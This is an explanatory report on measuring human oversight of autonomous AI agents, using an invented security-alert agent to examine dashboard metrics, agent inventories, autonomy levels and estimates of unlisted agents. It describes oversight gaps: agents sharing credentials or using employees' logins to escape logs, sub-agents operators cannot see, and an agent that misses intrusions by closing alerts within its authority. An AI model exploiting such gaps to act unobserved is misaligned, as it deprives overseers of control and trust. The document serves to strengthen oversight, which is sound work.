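# Measuring the quality of human oversight over autonomous AI agents

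## What is human oversight of an AI agent?

Human oversight of an AI agent means people watching a software system that acts on its own, noticing when it acts wrongly and correcting the mistake. For decades, researchers have studied similar work with older machines in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on that research in its framework for overseeing AI.

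Human oversight has become a practical concern in computer security, where teams that already used AI to find threats in large volumes of log data now increasingly let it act on what it finds. ISC2 (2026), a professional association for security staff, held a member workshop on the subject in May 2026. Almost everyone in the group reported bad outcomes from a decision their security AI had made, and almost nobody could claim to have fully documented and defensible processes. One workshop cannot show how common such outcomes are. As an example of the potential harm, an AI system could wrongly cut off an employee's login and alert colleagues to suspicious activity under that person's name.

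### What an agent is made of

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, describes an agent as a system that can plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps towards a user's goal. In short, an AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to choose and carry out steps towards a goal.

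The model, usually a large language model, interprets input and produces a plan. Its instructions set out its role and limits in plain language. Memory holds information from earlier work or outside sources. Tools connect the model to other software and turn its output into actions, such as changing a database or making a payment. IMDA adds two components for safety, controls and logging. Controls include access restrictions and human approvals, and logging records what the agent does.

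*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a change in what people delegate when they use AI agents. They now hand over discretion, the judgement about which procedure to follow, as well as action. The agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and either step can go wrong. An action that runs without a technical error may still be the wrong one, so an overseer has to check the judgement as well as the execution.

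### An agent that handles security alerts

A security operations team, which watches for signs of attack on a company's computers and accounts, might use an AI agent to handle alerts from its monitoring software. The software might send an alert when someone logs in from an unusual country or a program starts copying files in bulk. The agent reads each alert, looks up the computer and person involved, and then closes the alert as harmless, isolates the computer from the network, or disables the account.

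All of these decisions are security-relevant, meaning they change who or what can reach systems or data, or whether anyone notices an attack. Closing an alert may be the worst one to get wrong, even though it looks the mildest, because an intruder can then continue unnoticed.

The company and agent in this example are fictional, and the numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. In one month the agent handles 10,000 alerts. It closes 9,500, isolates 400 computers and asks to disable 100 accounts. It closes alerts and isolates computers on its own, but the team's analysts can review and reverse these actions. It must wait for an analyst's approval before it disables an account. The analysts are its overseers, the people responsible for noticing and correcting its errors.

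### Action space and autonomy

An agent's action space is everything its tools and permissions allow it to do. Its autonomy is how far it decides when and how to act without a person's approval. IMDA ties action space to the tools and the permissions on them, and autonomy to the agent's instructions and the degree of human involvement. The two vary separately, as its illustration of a software engineering agent shows:

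| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Lists files, but needs approval to read one; cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, tests it and releases it independently |

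If the company takes away the alert agent's permission to isolate computers, the agent's action space shrinks, but it still closes alerts as freely as before. If the company instead leaves the permission in place but requires an analyst to approve each isolation, the agent's action space stays the same and its autonomy decreases.

The distinction matters because, in IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions affect how bad a failure would be, while the agent's autonomy affects how likely one is. An organisation that only adds approvals therefore does not reduce the damage that a single mistaken approval can cause.

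An agent's autonomy can also differ from one action to the next, as the alert agent's does, so a single label for the whole agent leaves out these differences. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) advises security teams to grant authority for one kind of action at a time, and to record each workflow's level of autonomy, who is accountable for it and when the grant expires.

### Oversight and its effect

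Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it.

Under this definition, oversight must be deliberate, so a colleague who happens to notice that a laptop has lost its connection is not overseeing the agent. Somebody has to assign the role and train the person who fills it. Several people may also divide the work over different spans of time. For example, an analyst reverses one wrong isolation, an engineer sees a month of similar mistakes and rewrites the agent's instructions, and a compliance officer enforces a legal duty. The roles can overlap, so an analyst who uses the agent to clear her own queue may also be its overseer.

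Human oversight typically takes place while the system is running, according to Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar. For fast agents, that may be too late. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues for oversight through conditions that people set beforehand, including tripwires and levels of uncertainty at which the agent must hand over to a person. These conditions add to intervention during the run but do not replace it. A tripwire that alerts an analyst is of little use if the analyst cannot then judge the case.

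Gaube and colleagues write that effective oversight shows in "the reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms". This standard is demanding because it compares the harm that occurs with the harm that would have occurred without oversight, and no log contains the second. Counting the errors caught is also not enough, because severity matters too.

The alert agent shows how much severity matters. Suppose that 200 of its 10,000 decisions in the month are wrong: 150 closures of alerts that needed action, 40 isolations and 10 requests to disable an account. Suppose too that a wrong closure does 20 units of harm on average and each of the other errors does 1 unit. (A real team would not have these figures to hand.) Without oversight, the month's harm is 150 × 20 + 50 × 1 = 3,050 units. Analysts who catch 50 errors, a quarter of the total, remove 1,000 units of harm (about 33%) if all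 50 are wrong closures, but only 50 units (less than 2%) if they are the wrong isolations and requests. The wrong isolations are probably easier to catch, because an employee whose computer has been isolated will call to complain.

Overseers also make mistakes. For example, an analyst may reconnect a computer that the agent had rightly isolated. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight, and only the third takes full account of such mistakes. The first is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The second is error detection, in which the person spots bad behaviour and decides whether to override it. The third is synergy, in which the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone.

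### Four conditions for effective oversight

What must be true of an overseer's situation for any of this to work? Passi and Singh name four conditions.

- **Knowledge** is an adequate understanding of what the agent can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail. An analyst might know, for instance, that the agent often misjudges logins by staff who travel.
- **Observation** means that the overseer can see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps, assumptions and use of tools as well as its final output.
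- **Control** is the ability to direct how the agent works, by limiting its tools and data, requiring confirmation for some actions or forbidding others.
- **Intervention** means stepping in, in time, to find and fix a problem: pausing the agent, redirecting it, rolling back its work or shutting it down.

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. For example, an analyst will not press a stop button over a wrongly closed alert she has never seen. Yet in the agent systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention, some into control, and less into knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Their fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory, so it is better evidence of why oversight fails than of how often it fails in security teams.

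Gaube and colleagues break monitoring into the availability, detection and interpretation of information. When a login comes from a country where the employee has never worked, for example, the agent's record may omit the country, the analyst may miss it on the fortieth line, or the analyst may see it and assume the employee is on holiday. Each problem needs a different remedy, and a longer log helps only if the country was omitted.

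Langer and colleagues report a proposal that an effective overseer needs sufficient control and power, suitable access to what is going on, and fitting intentions. Control and access correspond roughly to Passi and Singh's conditions, but intentions are missing from their list of four and seem worth adding. An analyst may understand the agent, see everything it does, and have full authority to stop it, yet still approve every request immediately because her manager rewards a short queue.

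### Good agents, appointed overseers and good oversight

The quality of an agent, the existence of an overseer and the quality of the oversight are separate facts, though people often treat them as one. A few months from the invented company illustrate the difference. The share caught is the number of errors the analysts correct divided by the number the agent makes.

| Situation | Wrong decisions | Caught and corrected | Left standing | Share caught |
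|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, analysts who check | 200 | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| Better agent, analysts who trust it | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Original agent, an overseer in name only | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0% |

The company has fewer uncorrected errors with the better agent, 90 instead of 150, even though its oversight is worse. This combination is realistic. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent and failures become harder to notice. The company may accept worse oversight while the agent remains reliable. But if a new kind of attack doubles the agent's errors to 200 and the analysts still catch one in ten, 180 errors will go uncorrected, more than the 150 with the original agent.

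A "human in the loop" is a person with a place in an automated process, and a company can say it has one even if that person is an overseer in name only. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) rejects treating a human in the loop as a safeguard that is simply present or absent. The person may set the goal, approve a plan, confirm one transaction, watch a stream of activity or investigate afterwards, and each position comes with different information and a different delay. For example, someone who approves the plan "isolate infected computers" cannot catch the error when the agent later enters the wrong computer's name.

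If the design is poor, appointing an overseer can create false comfort. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users now carry almost all the burden of oversight, and that designers rarely ask whether effective oversight of a given system is possible.

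### Five properties and an inventory

Whether the four conditions can hold depends heavily on how an organisation builds and deploys its agent. Five properties are useful to check, though this grouping is provisional and not taken from any standard.

An agent is *constrained* if technical limits keep it to the actions the organisation has authorised. It is *explainable* if a person can find out why it made a particular decision. It is *auditable* if a protected record, the audit trail, lets someone who was not there establish what information it received, what it did and what it was allowed to do. It is *reproducible* if people can reconstruct a past run from its record and measure how often the agent reaches the same decision when given the same case again. It is *correctable* if a person can stop a wrong action and undo its effects in time to limit the harm.

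| Property | Condition it serves | A question about the alert agent |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | Control | Can it disable an account without an analyst's approval? |
| Explainable | Observation and knowledge | Which facts led it to close this alert? |
| Auditable | Observation | Does the record of an isolation include everything the agent had read? |
| Reproducible | Knowledge | If it receives one alert ten times, how often does it close it? |
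| Correctable | Intervention | How long does a wrongly isolated computer stay cut off? |

Reproducibility helps an overseer learn about an agent. An analyst who watches the agent close an alert correctly has learned little about it if the agent would isolate the computer on its next attempt at the same alert.

An agent can be auditable without being explainable. In *We Have AI Everywhere but Control Almost Nowhere*, a security leader's account of his own work, Nouman (2026) describes decisions that AI outputs had clearly shaped, although the logs did not show why the AI produced those outputs. A stop button also does not by itself make an agent correctable. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work on agents, particularly where their actions are irreversible. The analysts can restore a disabled account in a minute, but they cannot recover the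 files that an intruder copied during the week after a wrong closure.

All five properties depend on the organisation knowing that the agent exists, so it needs an agent inventory, a list of its agents with each one's owner, permissions and autonomy. IMDA recommends that a central system issue and track every agent's identity, together with its permissions. The list is hard to keep. Nouman expected to find a handful of approved pilots but found AI running across collaboration tools and customer-facing platforms, some of it switched on by the vendor's default settings. The inventory serves all four conditions, since nobody can know, observe, control or stop an agent without being aware that it exists.

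## Why do counts of security activity say little about oversight?

Long before AI agents arrived, security teams regularly sent their managers dashboards of headline figures. An organisation that wants to know whether people have an agent under control will probably look at these dashboards first. Most of the figures will be activity metrics, which measure how much work a team did or how quickly.

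### What the usual dashboard measures

Nouman's 2026 article for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, lists four typical security metrics: vulnerabilities closed, mean time to respond, policies implemented and controls deployed. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, so the number closed shows how many of these weaknesses the team has removed. Mean time to respond is the average delay between an alert and the team's reaction. Managers watch it because an intruder can do more damage when given more time. The number of policies shows whether staff have rules to follow, and the number of controls, such as malware scanners or second login checks, shows how widely protection is in place.

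The number of incidents handled has been the metric most often reported by security operations centres (SOCs) for ten years running. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 70% of respondents report it, and that it is the main figure teams use to set their budgets. (About 150 people answered the survey's metrics section.) Crowley objects that a rising count could mean either that the team is improving or that the threat is getting worse.

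Some of these habits come from other kinds of work. *Do Your SOC Metrics Incentivize Bad Behavior?* (2020), a guide from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, accepts mean time to resolution as a good metric for a network operations centre, where the aim is to keep services running. But it warns that the metric can do harm elsewhere. This is probably because a repaired network link visibly works again, while a closed alert looks the same whether or not there was an intruder behind it.

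### Nouman's argument

Nouman argues that the usual figures assume a stable set of assets and threats driven by people, and that AI undermines both assumptions. The set of things to protect keeps changing as staff adopt unapproved AI tools and the number of accounts belonging to software rather than people grows. Attackers also use AI to scout targets automatically and to move faster once they are inside, so dashboard figures can improve while the risk grows.

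An incomplete list of assets can inflate the share of systems that a team reports as updated. A team that has updated 950 of its 1,000 known systems reports 95%. If another 250 systems are missing from its list and nobody has updated them, the true share is 76%. Risk can also change while the list stays correct. Nouman, writing about his own work, describes a long-approved vendor that added an AI recommendation feature in a standard release. The feature began to affect customers almost immediately, although the company was nominally still using the same platform.

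He wants organisations to report how complete their inventory of AI systems is, how they classify models by risk, how fast non-human accounts are growing and whether they can trace decisions. Boards should also ask what percentage of AI use is visible and which autonomous decisions cannot be audited.

The article presents an argument without data. It gives no example of an organisation whose dashboard improved while its losses grew, and it does not test whether the proposed measures predict breaches, although Nouman thinks security metrics should. The two assumptions also explain only part of the problem. Even if a company had a stable list of computers and faced only human attackers, its count of closed alerts would still include those its agent should have left open. The proposed replacements are limited too, because a complete inventory and traceable decisions let an analyst check the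 agent's work but do not ensure that she does.

### NIST's four types of measure

*Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides security measures into four types, which help to identify what the dashboard lacks. The last column below applies these types to the analysts who oversee the alert agent, and is not part of NIST's guide.

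| Type | What it examines | NIST's example | For oversight of the alert agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Implementation** | Progress in putting controls in place | Percentage of systems with up-to-date patches | Percentage of the agent's kinds of decision that have a named overseer |
| **Effectiveness** | How well controls work | Five-year trend in the percentage of incidents due to badly configured access controls | Percentage of the agent's wrong decisions that analysts correct |
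| **Efficiency** | How timely controls are | Mean response time compared with the cost of the incident | Mean time analysts take to reverse a wrong isolation |
| **Impact** | Effect on the organisation's mission | Known costs of breaches at similar organisations | Cost of intrusions that both the agent and the analysts missed |

On the usual dashboard, counts of policies and controls are implementation measures, and mean time to respond is an efficiency measure. The number of vulnerabilities closed is only a count, and Schroeder and colleagues consider the mean time to fix a vulnerability more informative. None of these four figures measures whether oversight is effective. The guide notes that effectiveness measures may require several data points, which is probably one reason dashboards leave them out.

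### A month of closed alerts

The invented company's alert agent shows how much this omission can hide. Suppose that before the company had the agent, its analysts got through 4,000 of the month's 10,000 alerts and took four hours on average to respond. The agent handles all 10,000 and takes two minutes. Twenty of the alerts come from real intrusions, each from a different one, and the agent wrongly closes five of them. (Its other 145 wrong closures concern lesser problems, such as unwanted software.)

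| Figure | Analysts alone | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts handled | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Alerts nobody looked at | 6,000 | 0 |
| Mean time to respond | 4 hours | 2 minutes |
| Share of closed alerts that were not intrusions | Not measured | 99.95% |
| Share of real intrusions wrongly closed | Not measured | 25% |

The number of alerts handled, the backlog and the response time all improve. The agent correctly closed 9,495 of the 9,500 alerts it closed, or 99.95%, but this rate looks excellent only because intrusions are so rare. An agent that closed all 10,000 alerts without reading them would score 99.8%. The failure is visible in the share of real intrusions that the agent wrongly closed, which was 5 out of 20.

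An approval rule would also miss an agent that calls every alert a false alarm. *The future of governing AI agents*, an article by the security software vendor Elastic, points out that such an agent will never trigger a request for approval, because closing alerts is within its authority.

Missing 25% of intrusions may still be an improvement. If eight of the 20 intrusions were among the 6,000 alerts that nobody used to read, the company used to miss at least eight and now misses five. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security incidents, estimates from operational data that experienced analysts detect about 85–90% of real attacks. At that rate, they would catch 17 or 18 of the 20, compared with the agent's 15. But the same analysts correctly dismiss only 70–80% of false alarms, so at this volume they would leave roughly 2,000 to 3,000 harmless alerts for someone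 to follow up.

The 25% also describes the agent, not its overseers. If the analysts reopened four of the five closed alerts in time, one intruder got through, but if they reopened none, five did. The number of alerts handled, the backlog and the agent's response time would be the same either way.

One intrusion often sets off several alerts, so *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of AI alert handling, counts wrongly closed alerts separately from lost attacks, which have no alert left in the analysts' queue. Suppose the 20 alerts came from eight intrusions, and four of the five closed alerts belonged to intrusions that the agent acted on because of another alert. Only the intrusion behind the fifth closed alert would be lost, which is one in eight, or 12.5%.

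### When the clock stops

Speed is a large part of these agents' appeal. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a vendor's survey, 73% of respondents said they had adopted or would adopt AI to lower their mean time to respond.

Experts seem to disagree about this metric. Nouman lists it among the figures that need replacing. Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* reports that Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers time to detect and time to respond the only reportable metrics that show a SOC is working. But Chismon means the time a team takes to deal with an attack. He rejects the time taken to close a ticket (the record of an alert or task) because it encourages staff to dismiss alerts without investigating them.

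The mean time to respond depends heavily on whether a wrong closure counts as a response. Suppose the agent deals with 15 of 20 intrusions in two minutes each but wrongly closes the other five, which the company discovers after 30 days, or 43,200 minutes. The mean time to respond is then (15 × 2 + 5 × 43,200) ÷ 20, or about 10,800 minutes, which is seven and a half days. The dashboard still shows two minutes because it counts the wrong closures as responses. Using the median would not help, since it is also two minutes. If nobody ever discovers the five intrusions, they have no response time and drop out of the average.

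Timing real attacks is difficult because few should get in. According to Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead*, Chismon recommends simulated attacks. A red team attacks covertly, which is more realistic, while a purple team works openly and uses the time this saves to test more routes of attack.

The small number of intrusions also makes the miss rate hard to estimate. Five misses in 20 are consistent with a long-run miss rate anywhere from about 11% to 47%. Spot checks are slow to find such errors because a random sample of 100 of the 9,500 closed alerts has only about a 5% chance of including any of the five missed intrusions. The company can therefore measure its response time precisely with little effort, but needs extra work to get even a rough estimate of how many intrusions it misses.

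### Reporting workload and errors together

Tests of working agents also show that less work for analysts does not always mean better security. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded activity from a simulated company network and had several agent designs judge 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related. One design investigated each alert several times and took a majority vote. It sent only 8.5% of alerts to analysts, the lightest workload in the study, but dismissed 54.2% of the attack alerts. The paper's own design, in which separate agents propose, challenge and judge each decision, sent analysts 18.4% of alerts and dismissed 3.1% of the attack alerts.

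These tests ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and nearly all the attack alerts came from scans of web servers, so the miss rates are a poor guide to how current agents would perform in a real SOC. The warning about workload still applies to any model, because a system that dismissed every alert would send analysts no work and miss every attack, as Tsegai and colleagues note.

One remedy is to report the reduction in alerts together with the share of intrusions missed. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, proposes stating how much a system shortens the alert queue at a fixed miss rate, for example 2% or less. Under that rule, the invented company could not cite its agent's 95% closure rate, because the agent misses 25% of intrusions. Even a month with 20 intrusions and no misses would not show that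 the agent meets the 2% limit, because that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

### What activity metrics are good for

Activity metrics are easy to collect, because alert-management software already records when each alert arrived, when it was closed and by whom. They also show trends. If the alert agent normally closes 95% of alerts and the figure jumps to 99% the week after a model update, something has changed. The jump does not show whether the agent has become better or worse, so an analyst should check a sample of the extra closures. Chismon likewise accepts that a SOC manager may track ticket numbers to monitor the team's health from week to week, as long as nobody reports them outside the team. He would arguably keep them from the analysts too, since people tend to work towards the figures that others judge them by.

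Better measures also need these counts as denominators. If an agent wrongly isolates 40 computers in a month, that number means little without the total it isolated. If the total was 400, the error rate is 10%. If the agent later isolates 800 computers and gets 60 wrong, errors have risen by half, but the error rate has fallen to 7.5%. For a similar reason, Schroeder and colleagues say that organisations never fully retire implementation measures, which remain their record of what exists and what needs improvement.

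Activity metrics can even show that oversight is not happening. Suppose the company claims that an analyst reviews every alert the agent closes, and that a proper review takes three minutes. Reviewing 9,500 closures would take 475 hours a month. If the company has one analyst with 150 hours a month for this work, she can properly review at most 3,000, and at least 6,500 go without a proper review.

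## Which systems act on their own, and how many are unknown?

An organisation can only measure its oversight of the agents it knows about. Suppose a company's sales department has connected an agent to the customer database without telling the security team. Nobody reviews that agent's decisions, so its errors are missing from the company's counts of both errors made and errors caught.

Agents missing from the list are probably also less well controlled, because the approval process that adds an agent to the list usually assigns it an owner and limits its permissions. Good results for listed agents are therefore a poor guide to the rest.

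### How agents escape notice

Some agents arrive in updates to software an organisation already uses, much as the AI recommendation feature did in Nouman's account. IMDA advises organisations to ask suppliers for a separate identity for each agent and a log of the tools it uses. In one of IMDA's case studies, the pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, restricts agents in bought software to the supplier's own platform by default. This limits what an overlooked agent can reach, but it does not show how many such agents MSD has.

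Employees also bring in agents themselves, and a developer can install a coding agent on a laptop in minutes. Columbus (2026) reports in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* that one large American company searched its computers in August 2026 and found 18,000 active agents, although it had approved only 300. The example comes from a keynote in which the president of CrowdStrike, a security company, introduced a product that finds agents, so it may well be an extreme case.

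Agents that leave traces can still be hard to identify if they share credentials, the passwords or digital keys that identify a user or program. If five agents use the same key, the logs show one user, and if an agent uses an employee's login, the logs show the employee. *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026) reports a survey by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, commissioned by the security company Aembit, in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell what their agents did from what people did.

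An agent can also create other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, warns that operators cannot always see these sub-agents or the chain of tasks passed between them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature of AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, that can create unlimited sub-agents to complete a task. One entry on a list of agents may therefore represent dozens of programs.

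### Building an inventory

The company first needs a rule for which systems to count. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, which rules out a chatbot that only answers questions.

A search for agents also needs a rule for what counts as one agent. If 6,000 engineers each run the same three coding agents, the result could be 18,000 agents or three products. Overseers need to know who is responsible for an agent and what it can do, so a reasonable compromise is one entry for each combination of product, responsible team and set of permissions.

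The company then gathers candidates from several sources, since each source misses different agents. (An API, in the table below, is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.)

| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity system | Accounts and keys that belong to software | Agents that use an employee's login |
| Network and API logs | Programs that send requests to AI models | Agents in a supplier's cloud |
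| Code repositories | Agents that the company's developers built | Bought products |
| Purchasing records | Products that include agents | Free tools, and features that arrive after the purchase |
| Scans of employees' computers | Coding agents and other installed tools | Agents that run on servers |

The same agent may appear in several sources under different names, so someone has to match the records and find out who is responsible for each agent. IMDA recommends giving every agent a unique identity that it can prove cryptographically, and tying that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Organisations should also record whether the agent acts independently or on behalf of a particular user. An entry for the alert agent might look like this, with some extra fields that help its overseers:

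| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Own account and key, which no other agent uses |
| Owner | Head of security operations |
| Acts for | The company, not a particular employee |
| Permissions | Read alerts and staff records, close alerts, isolate computers, request that an account be disabled |
| Autonomy allowed | Closes alerts and isolates computers alone; needs approval to disable an account |
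| Autonomy in use | Share of each kind of action that an analyst approved last month |
| Sub-agents | May create up to three per alert, to look up information only |
| Supplier and model | Name and current version |
| Dates | Last seen running; next review |

Sub-agents that exist for a few seconds do not each need an entry, as long as the parent's entry states which ones it may create. The log should show what access the parent passed on. The six agencies recommend giving each delegation an expiry time and recording the chain of grants.

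### Comparing the registry with what is running

An inventory goes out of date as soon as someone starts or retires an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore advise organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents and periodically reconcile it with the agents actually running. Suppose the invented company has 120 agents in its registry and finds 80 active agents in a month of network logs. Sixty agents appear in both.

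| | In the logs | Not in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| **In the registry** | 60 | 60 |
| **Not in the registry** | 20 | Unknown |

Each of the 20 unregistered agents needs an owner and a review, or someone should shut it down. The 60 registered agents that do not appear in the logs need checking too. Some may be idle, and others may be running without being logged. Staff may also have stopped using an agent without cancelling its key, which an attacker could still steal and use.

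The agencies also recommend denying access to any agent or key that is not in the registry. An unregistered agent stops working, which gives its owner a reason to come forward. But the rule does not stop an agent that uses an employee's login, because the access system treats it as the employee. The rule could also interrupt important work if the registry is incomplete, so a company might start by only recording the requests it would have blocked.

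### Levels of autonomy

The inventory also has to show how far each agent acts on its own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels by the role of the agent's user. IMDA draws on the paper but uses four levels.

| Level and user's role | What the user does | Closest level in IMDA's framework |
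|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | Agent proposes, human operates |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Agent and human collaborate |
| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | No direct equivalent |
| 4. Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or needs consent for an important action | Agent operates, human approves |
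| 5. Observer | Watches, and can only shut the agent down | Agent operates, human observes |

The levels do not match exactly. At IMDA's lowest level, for example, a person approves every action but does not necessarily do the planning. An organisation should therefore state which scale it uses.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still have low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

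The alert agent's level of autonomy depends on the action. The analysts are approvers when it proposes to disable an account, but closer to observers when it closes an alert. Dayos, a business software company in one of IMDA's case studies, also varied the autonomy of its IT support agent by type of request. For each type, the company considered how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, although a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. It needs an engineer's approval to act on another 30% and does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

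Dayos put password resets and access requests in the group with the most autonomy because it considers them low-severity and fully reversible. That assessment seems too generous, since staff can change a password again but cannot take back what an impostor has already read.

A level also does not measure how well a person performs the role, so an overseer in name only can still count as an approver. Feng and colleagues make the related point that a level 4 agent carries similar risks to a level 5 agent if it needs only a simple approval to do what the level 5 agent does alone.

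### Scoring autonomy from code

If the owners of agents assign the levels themselves, the inventory depends on their honesty and on how well they know their own systems. Cihon and colleagues tried to score autonomy by inspecting an agent's code without running it. They rated five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy:

- the actions the agent can take;
- the environment it runs in, for example whether it can change the machine that hosts it;
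- the orchestration of its steps, which may be fixed in advance, flexible within limits or unlimited;
- the involvement of people;
- the ease with which people can observe what it does.

Some ratings depend largely on one setting. In AutoGen, a developer can make an agent ask for human input after every step, only about when to stop, or never.

Three researchers rated ten AutoGen applications. They gave seven the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, which means the agents never consult the user. They gave eight the highest autonomy rating for actions because the agents could run arbitrary code. All ten applications kept logs or displayed their activity.

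The raters agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they scored only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which are harder to review. This is a serious weakness for an inventory, since the actions an agent can take largely determine how much damage it can do.

In two of the applications, one sub-agent consulted a person, but the sub-agents that carried out the work did not. Someone who searched the code for a human approval setting would find one and might wrongly conclude that a person controlled the whole system.

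Ten open-source applications built with one framework are too few to show how much autonomy agents generally have. Code inspection is also impossible for many purchased products, because suppliers keep their code private. It is probably most useful as a quick first check on agents that an organisation has built itself.

Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how users and agents interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, it tries again with a person who only approves or rejects actions, and then with progressively more help until it reaches the threshold. The amount of help it needed determines its level. They describe this procedure but do not test it. Its use for measuring oversight is limited because the help an agent needs in a test may differ greatly from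 the supervision it gets at work.

### Autonomy on paper and in use

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requires the user to approve each action by default. But in Anthropic's data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. An inventory based on the default setting would wrongly record these sessions as requiring approval for each action.

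More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but the interruption rate is an activity metric and doesn't measure how many errors users missed.

An organisation that records only the median turn length can miss changes in the most autonomous uses. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little during the study, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

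Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. This suggests that people are less involved where the work is probably hardest to check. The study covers only one company's models, used an AI model to classify the actions, and may have missed later reviews in customers' own systems.

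This is why the alert agent's entry has separate fields for the autonomy allowed and the autonomy in use. Suppose an overworked analyst sets up automatic approval of requests to disable contractors' accounts, and 70 of the month's 100 disable requests now go through without review. The registry still lists an analyst as approving every request. Comparing the two fields each month would reveal the change.

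### Estimating how many agents are missing

Coverage is the share of an organisation's running agents that its inventory contains. It is hard to measure because nobody knows the total number of running agents. Reconciling lists helps only with agents that appear on at least one of them, but the overlap between two lists can be used to estimate how many agents appear on neither.

Suppose the company finds that all 60 registered agents missing from its logs are still running. It then has 120 agents in the registry, 80 in the logs and 60 on both, which makes 140 different agents. Of the 80 agents in the logs, 60 (75%) are in the registry. If the registry also contains 75% of all the company's agents, its 120 entries imply a total of 160:

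Estimated total = (agents on list 1 × agents on list 2) ÷ agents on both = 120 × 80 ÷ 60 = 160

About 20 agents are therefore on neither list. The registry covers an estimated 75% of agents, and will cover 87.5% once the company adds the 20 unregistered agents from the logs. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. With lists of this size, the number of agents on neither could plausibly range from about 10 to 40 through chance alone.

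The method assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that an agent's presence on one does not make it more or less likely to be on the other. This is often untrue. Suppose the company really has 200 agents, half of them built by its IT department and half brought in by employees, and that both lists are better at finding the IT department's agents:

| | IT department's agents | Employees' own agents | Total |
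|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| In the registry | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| In the logs | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| On both lists | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| On neither list | 4 | 56 | 60 |

The sizes of the two lists and their overlap have not changed, so the formula still gives 160. But 60 agents are missing from both lists, not 20. The estimate is too low because agents that are likely to appear on one list are also likely to appear on the other. If the company can tell the two groups apart, it can reduce this error by estimating each separately. Here that gives 90 × 60 ÷ 54 = 100 and 30 × 20 ÷ 6 = 100, although an overlap of only six agents makes the second figure very uncertain.

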